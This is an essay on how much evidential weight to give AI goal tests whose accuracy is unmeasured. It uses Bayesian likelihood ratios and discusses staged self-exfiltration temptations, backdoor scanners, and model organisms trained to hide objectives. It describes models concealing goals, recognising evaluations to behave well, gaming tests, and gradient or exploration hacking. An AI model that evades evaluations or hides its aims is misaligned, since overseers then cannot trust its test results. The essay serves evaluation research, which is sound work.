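# Assigning weight to AI goal tests whose validity has never been measured

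## Goal tests and what it means for their validity to be unmeasured

Developers train a large language model on text and then on feedback about its answers. Any aims the model has come from this training, and they may differ from what the developers intended. Good behavior in ordinary use is weak evidence about those aims, because a model that shares its developers' aims can give the same answers as one that behaves well only to earn high scores. Researchers have therefore devised procedures to test for particular unwanted aims, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. A goal test is a procedure whose result evaluators take as evidence about whether an AI system has a specified goal. The system being tested is called the target model, and a result that indicates the goal is called positive.

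Some goal tests are staged temptations. Evaluators let the model find what looks like an unwatched chance to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a server outside its developers' control, and record whether it does so. The obvious worry is that the model may recognize it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

In an interrogation, researchers question the model instead. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which four teams looked for an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Some asked the model to rate itself on traits such as honesty and evil, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also began its answer for it as a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes completed the note by naming reward models, the automated graders that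 score answers during training.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read that too. They might tell the model that nobody sees its scratchpad, give it a task that its training rewards but that it has some reason to object to, and then search the scratchpad for a plan to look compliant while pursuing something else. Evaluators can also skip the text and read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it computes. Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits those numbers into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. Their model had learned that reward models overrate recipes containing chocolate. While it wrote a recipe with chocolate where none belonged, features for reward-model errors were active alongside features for cooking.

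### Accuracy and weight

Two numbers describe a goal test's validity, meaning how well its result tracks whether the model has the goal. The sensitivity, *s*, is the probability of a positive result when the model has the goal. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the probability of a positive result when the model lacks it.

An evaluator who knows both numbers can work out how far a result should shift an opinion. The evaluator takes the odds, before the test, that the model has the goal (the prior odds) and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model has the goal divided by its probability if it does not. The ratio is $s/f$ for a positive result and $(1-s)/(1-f)$ for a negative one. The weight of a result is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 has a weight of zero and leaves the odds unchanged, and a negative weight lowers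 the odds that the model has the goal.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a guard model, which screens another model's outputs. When its alarm threshold was set to flag 1% of acceptable outputs, the guard caught 38.8% of misaligned ones on average. A goal test judges a whole model rather than single outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a goal test had these two rates and that an evaluator started with a 2% probability that the target model has the goal. A positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 38.8 and a weight of about 3.7, and would raise the probability to 44%. A negative result would have a ratio of 0.62 and a weight of about −0.5, and would lower the probability only to 1.2%, because the test misses most models that have the goal.

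The threshold also matters, because a looser one catches more but makes each alarm weaker evidence. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the same guard caught 44.1%, and the likelihood ratio for an alarm fell from 38.8 to 22.

### Validation, and three ways it can be missing

To measure *s* and *f*, researchers need models whose goals they already know, so they train some, called model organisms, to have a known goal or hidden behavior. They then run the test on these models and on clean ones, and count the positives in each group. For example, Anthropic's team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the five it hadn't practiced, which is the evidence that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models instead of 47 separate habits. The team also trained it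 never to admit this.

Both rates have been measured on whole models for a test that addresses a related problem, detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backdoor scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. That makes *s* about 88%. The estimate of *f* is zero, but it is uncertain because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

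Few goal tests come with even this much. Many have never been run on a single model with a known goal, so both rates are unknown. Documentation can hide this gap. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, a documentation scheme from Meta, ask designers in what ways their evaluation is valid, and remark that whether evaluations measure what they claim "remains underexamined". Designers can answer without giving an error rate. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sets out a manual protocol for admitting a benchmark to a test suite. Reviewers read roughly 25 raw examples and 25 model responses, and confirm, among other things, that the labels are right and that the responses show the target behavior rather than a misunderstanding of the setup. This is sensible quality control, but it cannot yield *s* or *f* for a goal,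 because the reviewers do not know which of the responding models have that goal.

Without known cases to check it against, a behavioral test shows only how a model behaves. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such tests directly measure only conduct under the test conditions. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, argues that researchers should avoid the language of intent unless they have causal evidence about the model's internal mechanism. Most goal tests cannot meet that standard. A looser one may be defensible when the aim is to set a probability rather than prove a claim, but the inference from behavior to goal would still need some support.

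Other researchers have measured only sensitivity, because they included no clean models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, all with an implanted behavior. In Anthropic's smaller exercise, three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. But the teams investigated a single model and knew that something was wrong with it, so the exercise didn't show how often they would have reported a hidden objective in a clean model. An interrogator who accused every model of having the goal would score perfectly in a trial without clean models. The weight of a positive result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, *f*. With an illustrative sensitivity of 80%, the likelihood ratio is 16 if *f* is 5% and 1 if *f* is 80%.

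The remaining gap is harder to notice because both numbers exist, but they were measured on models unlike the target. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner, which reconstructs triggers as Microsoft's does, on models with two kinds of fault. On a publicly available model with an explicit trigger phrase, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and gave a detection score of 0.86. It flagged none of 18 models that had been poisoned at the level of a whole task, so that the bias appears without any trigger phrase. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17, even though the text the scanner extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the biased content. An evaluator who assumed the 88% sensitivity that Microsoft measured on triggered models would have cut the odds of poisoning by a factor of about eight for each of these models. Less visible differences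 between models can matter too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites earlier work in which interpretability findings depended strongly and unpredictably on the recipe used to train the organism.

### A check that looks like validation

Partial checks are sometimes called validation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about misbehaving AI to see whether such text makes models misbehave. They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

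To check the questions, the team gave them to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose.

The check shows that a capable model can tell which answer is which. It does not establish a false-positive rate under 1% or a sensitivity of 99%. In the second run GPT-5.2 had no misaligned goal; it was following an instruction that listed what a misaligned AI prioritizes (self-preservation, power-seeking and deception). A model that recognizes the misaligned option almost every time can also avoid it almost every time, and a model with a goal to hide has a reason to do so. It would then score like an aligned model. In that case *s* equals *f*, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a good score has a weight of zero.

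Tice and colleagues claim only that the questions accurately measure "obvious forms of misalignment", and they use them on small models, which are far less able than frontier models to act a part. Legibility is the right thing to check for that purpose. The problem arises when someone uses the test on a frontier model and assumes the original validation still applies.

Their second check comes nearer to validation because it examines whether the test detects a change in the models themselves. It relies on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer often becomes misaligned much more broadly. The team fine-tuned each of their four main models on bad medical advice, on risky financial advice and on reckless sports recommendations. All the resulting models chose misaligned actions in the test substantially more often than before.

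The result has two limits. First, these models display their misalignment openly. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one recommended absolute censorship. The test's sensitivity to open misalignment may be little guide to its sensitivity to concealed misalignment. Second, the test produces a rate, so *s* and *f* have no values until somebody decides which rate counts as positive. Under the same helpful-assistant instruction, one of the models scored 9% and another 34% before any harmful fine-tuning. The known cases also depend on cutoffs. Tice and colleagues counted an answer as emergently misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a rate reported at a single pair of thresholds can mix real differences between models with the effects of the chosen cutoff.

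A more careful version of the check tests both a known misaligned model and an unmodified one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) first ran its questions and judge on a published misaligned model, with a plan to stop the study if the model scored below 15%. It scored 24%. The judge also scored 400 answers from the original model before any fine-tuning and marked none as misaligned. On a shorter sample, three published misaligned models scored 6.7%, 29.2% and 17.5%, so scores for known positives differed more than fourfold.

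### Planting faults of known strength

That spread raises the question of how strong a fault must be before a test detects it. A 2026 proposal borrows from mutation testing in software, where engineers insert bugs on purpose and count how many the test suite catches. For alignment tests, developers would fine-tune models to have controlled faults, such as sycophancy, selective compliance or subtle power-seeking, and record the fraction that the test detects. Each fault then varies in strength, for example from sycophancy in 5% of answers to 50%. Plotting the probability of detection against strength gives a curve for each kind of fault, which shows the weakest fault the test can detect. The height of the curve at strength zero is the false-positive rate, so the method also needs models without inserted faults.

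*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) contains a small series of this sort for backdoors. The researchers trained six adapters (small add-ons that alter a model's behavior) on data containing 0 to 50 poisoned examples. Their detector put 21 phrases in front of the model's input and recorded how often each triggered the planted behavior.

| Poisoned examples | Highest rate for any phrase | Mean rate over all phrases |
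|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The detector's reading rises with the number of poisoned examples, as it should. At five examples it matches the reading for the clean adapter, which the researchers explain by saying that the poisoning had failed to create a working backdoor for the detector to find. Strength is better defined by the model's behavior than by its training data. The series makes detection easier than it would be for an unfamiliar model, because the 21 phrases included the real trigger, which nobody would have in that case. With only one adapter at each dose, the series shows how the reading grows but doesn't give the probability of detection that the proposal requires.

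A full set of curves would take many fine-tuned models for every kind of fault, which is expensive at the frontier. A more basic problem is that a capable model, unlike ordinary software, might notice it is being tested and hide its fault. A curve drawn from models that don't hide their faults could therefore overstate what the test would catch in one that does.

An evaluator with a release decision due next week may have a transcript in which the model gave in to a temptation that nobody has ever tried on a model with a known goal. Ignoring the transcript, which may seem cautious, multiplies the odds that the model has the goal by 1. That is correct only if a model without the goal would give in exactly as often as a model with it. Taking the transcript at face value assumes that *f*, the rate at which models without the goal give in, is close to zero. The evaluator has no measurements to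 support either assumption, but any release decision will implicitly assign the transcript a weight.

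## How uncertainty about a test's accuracy becomes a weight

An evaluator with no measurements of *s* and *f* can still have opinions about them. After reading the transcript of a staged temptation, the evaluator might think there is about an even chance that the scenario separates models with the goal from models without it. Doctors have the same difficulty with new diagnostic tests. *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (Winkler and Smith, 2004) showed that a doctor who is unsure of a test's accuracy can still work out a single probability for the patient, with little change to the usual formula.

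### Expected accuracy

The evaluator first spreads probability over the values that *s* and *f* might have. Let $\pi(s,f)$ be this distribution, and let $G$ mean that the target model has the goal. To find the probability of a positive result from a model with the goal, the evaluator averages over all the possible values of *s*, weighting each by its probability under $\pi$. The average is the expected value of *s*:

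$$P(+\mid G)=\iint s\,\pi(s,f)\,ds\,df=E[s]$$

The same step for a model without the goal gives $P(+\mid \text{not } G)=E[f]$. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for a positive result, and subtracting each from 1 before dividing gives the ratio for a negative result:

$$LR_{+}=\frac{E[s]}{E[f]}\qquad\qquad LR_{-}=\frac{1-E[s]}{1-E[f]}$$

The derivation uses the same distribution $\pi$ for models with and without the goal, so it assumes that learning whether the target has the goal would not, by itself, change the evaluator's opinion of the test. If it would, for instance because only a model able to fool the test could have acquired the goal, the evaluator has to calculate E[*s*] and E[*f*] from different distributions.

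Suppose the evaluator thinks the test is equally likely to work, with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, or to be uninformative, giving a positive result 30% of the time regardless of the model's goals. Then E[*s*] is 0.55 and E[*f*] is 0.20.

| Evaluator's belief (illustrative) | Ratio for a positive | Weight | Ratio for a negative | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test certainly works | 8 | 2.08 | 0.22 | −1.50 |
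| 50% chance that it works | 2.75 | 1.01 | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| The test is certainly uninformative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the test has an even chance of being worthless, a positive result carries about half as much weight. For an evaluator who began with a 2% probability that the target has the goal, a positive result would raise that probability to 14% if the test certainly worked, but only to 5.3% with the doubt included.

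### Why averaging the ratios gives the wrong answer

Suppose tests of this kind, half of them working, are run on 1,000 models with the goal and 1,000 without it. Among the models with the goal, the working tests produce 400 positives and the uninformative ones 150. Among the models without the goal, the working tests produce 50 positives and the uninformative ones 150. That makes 550 true positives and 200 false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2.75. Directly averaging the ratios for a working test (8) and an uninformative one (1) gives 4.5, which is too high.

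Three quarters of the false alarms come from uninformative tests, and a plain average ignores this. The correct ratio is also an average, but it weights each possible ratio by the false-positive rate that goes with it:

$$\frac{E[s]}{E[f]}=\frac{E\left[f\cdot\frac{s}{f}\right]}{E[f]}=\frac{0.1\times 8+0.3\times 1}{0.1+0.3}=2.75$$

Plain averaging is safe when the evaluator knows *f*, because every possible ratio then has the same denominator.

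Plain averaging fails a check that Alan Turing devised in wartime codebreaking. *Weight of Evidence*, a survey by I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing, reports Turing's finding that the expected likelihood ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. In the example, a target that lacks the goal has a 20% chance of a positive result, with a ratio of 2.75, and an 80% chance of a negative one, with a ratio of 0.5625. The expected ratio is 1, as it should be. Plain averaging gives ratios of 4.5 and 0.61 instead, for an expected ratio of 1.39. When a model lacks the goal, an evaluator who used these ratios would still raise the odds that it has the goal by an average of 39% per test.

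The error grows when a test looks very good. Suppose, again for illustration, that an evaluator is 90% sure that a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, and sees a 10% chance that a fault makes the test positive 90% of the time for any model. The test's ratio is 900 if it works and 1 if it has the fault, so the plain average is about 810, but the correct ratio is 9.9. Since E[*s*] cannot exceed 1, the ratio for a positive result can never exceed 1/E[*f*], and a 10% chance of this fault alone puts E[*f*] at 0.09 or more. Ruling out the fault would raise the ratio to 900, while no improvement in the working test could raise it above about 11.

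Winkler and Smith warn against a related mistake, which is to average the final probabilities using the evaluator's beliefs about the test's accuracy from before the result. In the two-state example with a 2% starting probability, a positive result gives a final probability of 14% if the test works and 2% if it doesn't. Weighting each case at the original 50% gives an average of 8%. The correct figure is 5.3%, because the positive result is also evidence about the test. The target probably lacks the goal, so a working test had only an 11.4% chance of coming out positive, compared with 30% for an uninformative one. The positive result therefore lowers the probability that the test works from 50% to 28%, and averaging with these revised weights gives 5.3%.

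Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare enzyme deficiency in a program that had already screened about 13,000. Under one set of assumptions, the correct calculation gave her a 5% chance of having the disorder, while averaging over the earlier beliefs gave 14%. Follow-up tests showed she didn't have it.

### Complete ignorance gives no weight

Some evaluators may have no idea whether a positive result is more likely from a model with the goal or from a model without it. Their beliefs about *s* and *f* are then interchangeable: for any two numbers *x* and *y*, they consider it just as likely that *s* = *x* and *f* = *y* as that *s* = *y* and *f* = *x*. In symbols, $\pi(x,y)=\pi(y,x)$. It follows that

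$$E[s]=\iint x\,\pi(x,y)\,dx\,dy=\iint x\,\pi(y,x)\,dx\,dy=E[f]$$

The middle step swaps the arguments of $\pi$, which symmetry allows, and the last integral is the definition of E[*f*] with the variables renamed. The likelihood ratio is 1 for both positive and negative results, so both have a weight of zero.

Such an evaluator might even be certain that the test is informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and a 50% chance that the numbers are the other way round. The result is then strong evidence, but the evaluator can't tell whether it is evidence for or against the goal. Plain averaging fails badly here, because it would make the evaluator more confident that the model has the goal whatever the test showed. The possible ratios for a positive result are 9 and 1/9, which average about 4.6, and the possible ratios for a negative result are the same.

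All the weight therefore has to come from reasons to think that *s* exceeds *f*. Rewriting the ratio makes this explicit:

$$\frac{E[s]}{E[f]}=1+\frac{E[s-f]}{E[f]}$$

The evaluator only needs to expect *s* to be larger on average, not to be sure that it is. For a staged escape, the evaluator might expect this because a model that wants to avoid shutdown has a motive to copy itself and other models don't. If the evaluator suspects that models with the goal recognize the trap and behave unusually well, that would be a reason to expect a smaller *s*.

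The ratio depends on its denominator as well as on the expected gap between *s* and *f*, which is 0.35 in the two-state example. If the uninformative version of the test gives a positive result 90% of the time instead of 30%, the gap is still 0.35, but E[*f*] rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and the ratio for a positive result falls from 2.75 to 1.70. A negative result becomes stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.30 instead of 0.56, because the uninformative version now seldom gives one.

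### Repeated results from one doubtful test

For a single result only the expected values matter. An evaluator who is certain that *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.20 gets a ratio of 2.75 for one positive, exactly as in the two-state example, where the evaluator is far less sure. The spread of belief starts to matter when evaluators run the test again. If *s* were known, the probability of *k* positives in a row from a model with the goal would be $s^k$. Averaging over the possible values gives $E[s^k]$, and the likelihood ratio becomes

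$$\frac{E[s^k]}{E[f^k]}$$

This generally differs from multiplying *k* copies of the single-result ratio together. The formula assumes that a faulty test stays faulty in every run and that the runs are otherwise independent. The table compares the correct ratio with simple multiplication for both versions of the example.

| Positives in a row (illustrative) | Uninformative test positive 30% of the time: correct | Multiplied | Uninformative test positive 90% of the time: correct | Multiplied |
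|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 7.30 | 7.56 | 1.77 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 1.70 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 18,200 | 24,700 | 1.31 | 202 |

When the faulty test is positive only 30% of the time, multiplying the ratios does little harm, because ten positives in a row would be almost impossible unless the test worked and the model had the goal. When the faulty test is positive 90% of the time, repeating it is nearly useless. The second positive raises the ratio a little, the third cancels that gain, and after ten the ratio has fallen to 1.31, because the faulty test would also tend to produce a long unbroken run of positives. Six positives and four negatives would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 8.8, because the faulty test would rarely give four negatives.

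A goal test could have this kind of fault. An automated grader might count any mention of the outside server as an escape attempt, or the scenario might be so confusing that most models copy the files to be helpful. Running the scenario a hundred times would then produce a high count of escape attempts but very little evidence about the goal.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed, based on experiments with witnesses, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also supposed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even with one bad line-up in 10,000,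 ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence of guilt than three.

An evaluator can do much better by trying the test once on a model known to lack the goal. In the version where the faulty test is positive 90% of the time, a negative result on this clean model raises the probability that the test works from 50% to 90%. One positive on the target then has a ratio of 4.5, which is higher than any number of consecutive positives on the target alone could produce. If the clean model also tests positive, the ratio falls to 1.09 and the evaluator can give the test almost no weight. This method assumes that the fault affects both models alike, so the clean model should resemble the target.

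Good, who uses the same logarithmic weight, explains that adding it to the log-odds before the evidence gives the log-odds after it. Weights from several results can always be added if the evaluator calculates each one in light of the earlier results. Weights calculated separately can be added only if the results are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Repeated runs of a doubtful test break this condition, because the evaluator also learns something about the test from each result.

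Turing measured weight in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and Good puts one deciban at about the smallest weight human judgment can perceive. In the 90% version of the example, the first positive result adds 2.3 decibans and the second adds 0.17.

### Bovens and Hartmann's model of partly reliable sources

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a model with the same structure to study how doubtful instruments can support a scientific hypothesis. The hypothesis makes some observable consequence more likely: the consequence holds with probability *p* if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability *q* if it is false. The instrument is reliable with probability *r*, in which case it reports correctly whether the consequence holds. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with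 probability *a* whatever the facts. The likelihood ratio for one positive report is

$$\frac{rp+(1-r)a}{rq+(1-r)a}$$

Setting *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5 reproduces both versions of the example, with *a* = 0.3 in one and *a* = 0.9 in the other. Bovens and Hartmann also assume that the instrument's reliability is independent of the hypothesis, which they consider plausible as long as the reasons for trusting the instrument don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

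Their model is useful for goal tests because it separates two doubts that *s* combines. The parameters *p* and *q* cover whether the goal shows up in behavior at all, and *r* and *a* cover whether the procedure reads that behavior correctly. A test could pair a flawless grader with a temptation that models with the goal ignore, or a well-chosen temptation with a very unreliable grader.

The distinction also matters for repetition. Staging a new temptation checks a new consequence of the goal with the same doubtful instrument. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive then lowers confidence in the hypothesis whenever

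$$pqr+a(1-r)(p+q-a)<0$$

A second positive can lower the combined ratio only if *a* is larger than *p* + *q*. This means that a broken instrument gives positives very often and the consequence is not common even when the hypothesis is true. In the 90% version, *a* equals *p* + *q*, so the second positive still helps slightly. If only 60% of models with the goal took the bait, instead of 80%, the ratio would be 1.50 for the first positive and 1.43 for the two together.

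Scoring the same transcript twice with the same grader tests the same consequence twice. In the model, a second positive then always raises confidence, because an unreliable grader is treated as a randomizer, which could easily have contradicted itself. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to this assumption and models unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. This seems closer to how graders fail, since one that misreads a transcript is likely to misread it the same way next time.

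Suppose a broken grader has a 90% chance of being stuck on "positive" and a 10% chance of being stuck on "negative". Ten positive scores for one transcript then give the same ratio as one positive score, 1.70. Positives on new temptations give a lower ratio than they did with a randomizer, falling to 1.69 at the second and 1.12 at the tenth. An evaluator who plans to repeat a test should therefore consider how it might fail as well as how often.

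### Whether the starting beliefs are arbitrary

A critic will object that the evaluator invented the 50%, and therefore the ratio computed from it. Forensic scientists have argued about this for years, because courts ask them for likelihood ratios even when the data are thin. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues reply in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* that a probability describes what a person knows, and that it can be subjective without being arbitrary. *In Defence of Subjectivity*, by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, likewise denies that a lack of frequency data is an insurmountable obstacle. They would have the expert supply the likelihood ratio and the court supply the prior odds. For a goal test, the evaluator who knows the test would supply the ratio, and whoever decides about release would judge how likely the goal was before the test.

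This supports using a personal probability, but it doesn't settle what two evaluators should do when they disagree. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) faced that problem in *The First Positive*, since nobody had formally assessed the false-positive rate of Casey's screening test beforehand. They tried several starting distributions for that rate. Their main one had a mean of 1 in 1,000, which fell to 1 in 14,000 after the 13,000 results without a false positive, and it gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. When they started with more confidence in the 1-in-1,000 figure, the rate ended at 1 in 2,300, which implies a chance of about 1%. When they started with a lower but less certain estimate, it ended at 1 in 30,000, which implies about 11%. They suggest that one option when experts disagree is to report each starting belief with the answer it leads to, since the same follow-up may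 be right in every case.

Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead of a single one, so it gives a range of likelihood ratios. In the two-state example, suppose the chance that the test works is between 20% and 80%, and the uninformative test is positive between 30% and 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a positive result then ranges from 1.19 to 5.0, which raises the probability that the target has the goal from 2% to between 2.4% and 9.3%. A developer who would delay a release only above 10% would make the same decision anywhere in this range. If the threshold were 5%, the decision would depend on where in the range the probability fell, so the developer would have a reason to find out more about the test before deciding.

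Taroni and colleagues oppose reporting ranges. They argue that the likelihood ratio already accounts for uncertainty about the underlying rate, because it uses that rate's expected value, and that a court cannot multiply its prior odds by an interval. Reporting only the lower end, as some forensic scientists do for caution, means choosing a value the expert considers improbable. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply, accepts the likelihood-ratio framework but disagrees about how to treat this uncertainty. Good regards interval-valued probabilities as more fundamental than sharp ones, but uses sharp ones for simplicity.

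Taroni and colleagues seem to be right for an evaluator who has one result and must act on it. E[*s*]/E[*f*] already includes the doubt, so a reader who lowers the ratio after seeing a wide range will count the same doubt twice. But a single ratio isn't enough for people who will test further. A ratio of 2.75 could come from someone who is sure of the rates or from someone who thinks the test may be worthless, and the two should react differently to a positive result on a clean model. Publishing the beliefs about *s* and *f* along with the ratio would let others update them.

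Widening the set until nobody objects also fails, because if every distribution is allowed, the ratio can be anything from zero to infinity. If the evaluator requires only that E[*s*] is at least as large as E[*f*], a positive result cannot lower the odds but could raise them by any amount. To set a finite upper limit on the ratio, the evaluator needs a reason to think that the test sometimes gives false alarms, and to set a lower limit above 1, a reason to think that it detects the goal.

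In Casey's case, much of the constraint came from data. The disorder occurs in perhaps 1 in 250,000 births, so the 13,000 screened babies were almost certainly all healthy, and their results measured *f*. Developers don't know that unwanted goals are similarly rare, so negative results on ordinary models don't measure *f* in the same way. For the starting distribution, Smith and colleagues recommend asking the people who know the test best. Their answers should reflect how the test works, how it did in early laboratory use, how similar tests have performed and how often people make mistakes in running it.

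## Estimating accuracy from the mechanism a test relies on

Every goal test depends on an assumption about how the goal would lead to a positive result. A staged escape, for example, works only if a model with the goal of avoiding shutdown finds the unguarded server, copies itself there and leaves a record that a grader can read. An evaluator who has no test results from models whose goals are known can still estimate how likely each step is.

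1. List the conditions that must all hold for the goal to produce a positive result.
2. Give each condition a probability, assuming that the model has the goal and that the earlier conditions hold. The product of these probabilities, *c*, is the probability that the goal produces a positive.
3. List the other causes of a positive, which can also operate in a model without the goal, and give each a probability. If the causes are independent, multiply together the probabilities that each is absent and subtract the product from 1. The result is *f*.
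4. Combine the two. A model with the goal can test positive by either route, so $s = 1-(1-c)(1-f)$.

These values of *s* and *f* then take the place of E[*s*] and E[*f*] in the formula for the likelihood ratio.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If an evaluator estimates each condition separately, ignoring the earlier ones, the product of the probabilities will usually be too small. For example, a model whose goal is active is probably looking for opportunities, so it is more likely to notice one than a model chosen at random. Long lists of conditions also tend to make the product too small, because people seldom give any condition a probability of 1.

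### A staged temptation

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.

| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| The goal is active in this context | 0.7 |
| The model notices the opportunity | 0.8 |
| The model doesn't recognize the test, or ignores the fact | 0.5 |
| The grader judges the transcript correctly | 0.9 |
| All four (*c*) | 0.25 |

Other things can also produce a positive. The model may treat the scenario as fiction and play the rogue AI (0.03), it may misread the task and copy the files as a backup (0.04), or the grader may mistake an innocent transcript for an escape (0.03). The probability that at least one of these happens is *f* = 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.097. They can also happen in models with the goal, so *s* is 0.32.

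The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.4 for a positive result and 0.75 for a negative one, with weights of 1.2 and −0.29. An evaluator who starts with a 2% probability that the target has the goal would move to 6.4% after a positive result and 1.5% after a negative one.

Putting the expression for *s* into the two ratios shows which estimates matter for which result:

$$LR_{+}=1+\frac{c\,(1-f)}{f}\qquad\qquad LR_{-}=1-c$$

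The other causes drop out of the second ratio, so preventing false alarms doesn't change the weight of a negative result. It can, however, make a positive result much stronger evidence. If a clearer task prevented the misreading and a human reader caught all the grader's false alarms, *f* would fall to 0.03 and the ratio for a positive result would rise to 9.1.

The third condition affects both ratios, and it is the hardest to estimate. If its probability is 0.1 instead of 0.5, *c* falls to 0.05 and the ratios become 1.5 and 0.95. A negative result would then lower the 2% only to 1.9%.

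### Hubinger's four kinds of evaluation

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave an early statement of this kind of reasoning in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He sorted evaluations by what evaluators do to the model and named the assumption each kind depends on.

| What evaluators do | Key assumption |
|---|---|
| Observe the model's behavior without further training | The model isn't gaming the evaluation |
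| Train the model on the task by rewarding success, then observe it | No exploration hacking: the model doesn't avoid the successful attempts that training would reward |
| Train the model on examples of the same kind as the test items, then observe it | No gradient hacking: the model doesn't manipulate how training changes it |
| Assess how well they understand the model's internal workings | "???" |

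Hubinger most trusted evaluations that train the model on the task, because gradient hacking seems very difficult. These evaluations show what a model can do when trained to do it, but a goal test is meant to measure what the model would try to do by default, and training it on the task would invalidate the result. The remaining options are observation without training, which Hubinger expected to be unreliable for advanced systems, and tests based on understanding the model, whose underlying assumption he could not yet name.

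He argued against relying on plain observation because a model that knows it is being evaluated can give whatever answer it likes, with no training to penalize a false one. He also expected evaluators to fail at making tests that a model couldn't tell from real situations, because some evidence is easier to check than to fake. In an example he took from Paul Christiano, a model misbehaves only after it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but no evaluator can produce them for a test. Such a model would also miss nearly every real opportunity to misbehave.

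For Hubinger, an evaluator must be able to rule out gaming on grounds other than the tests themselves. The chain instead assigns gaming a probability. Let *r* be the probability that a model with the goal recognizes the test, and *i* the probability that, if it does, it acts on the goal anyway. The third condition then has probability $(1-r)+r\,i$. The example's 0.5 could come from a model that recognizes the test 60% of the time and acts on the goal anyway in one sixth of those cases. Researchers have since collected evidence on both probabilities.

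### How often models recognize tests

Researchers can study recognition by showing a model transcripts and asking which come from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acts as an agent, as it does in a staged escape.

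Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on recognition during ordinary work, because they asked the models outright. Spontaneous remarks give a lower bound, which can fall while the rate measured by asking rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. When the institute's evaluators asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions of suspicion fell from 11.0% of tests to 2.3%, so an evaluator who counted only those would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

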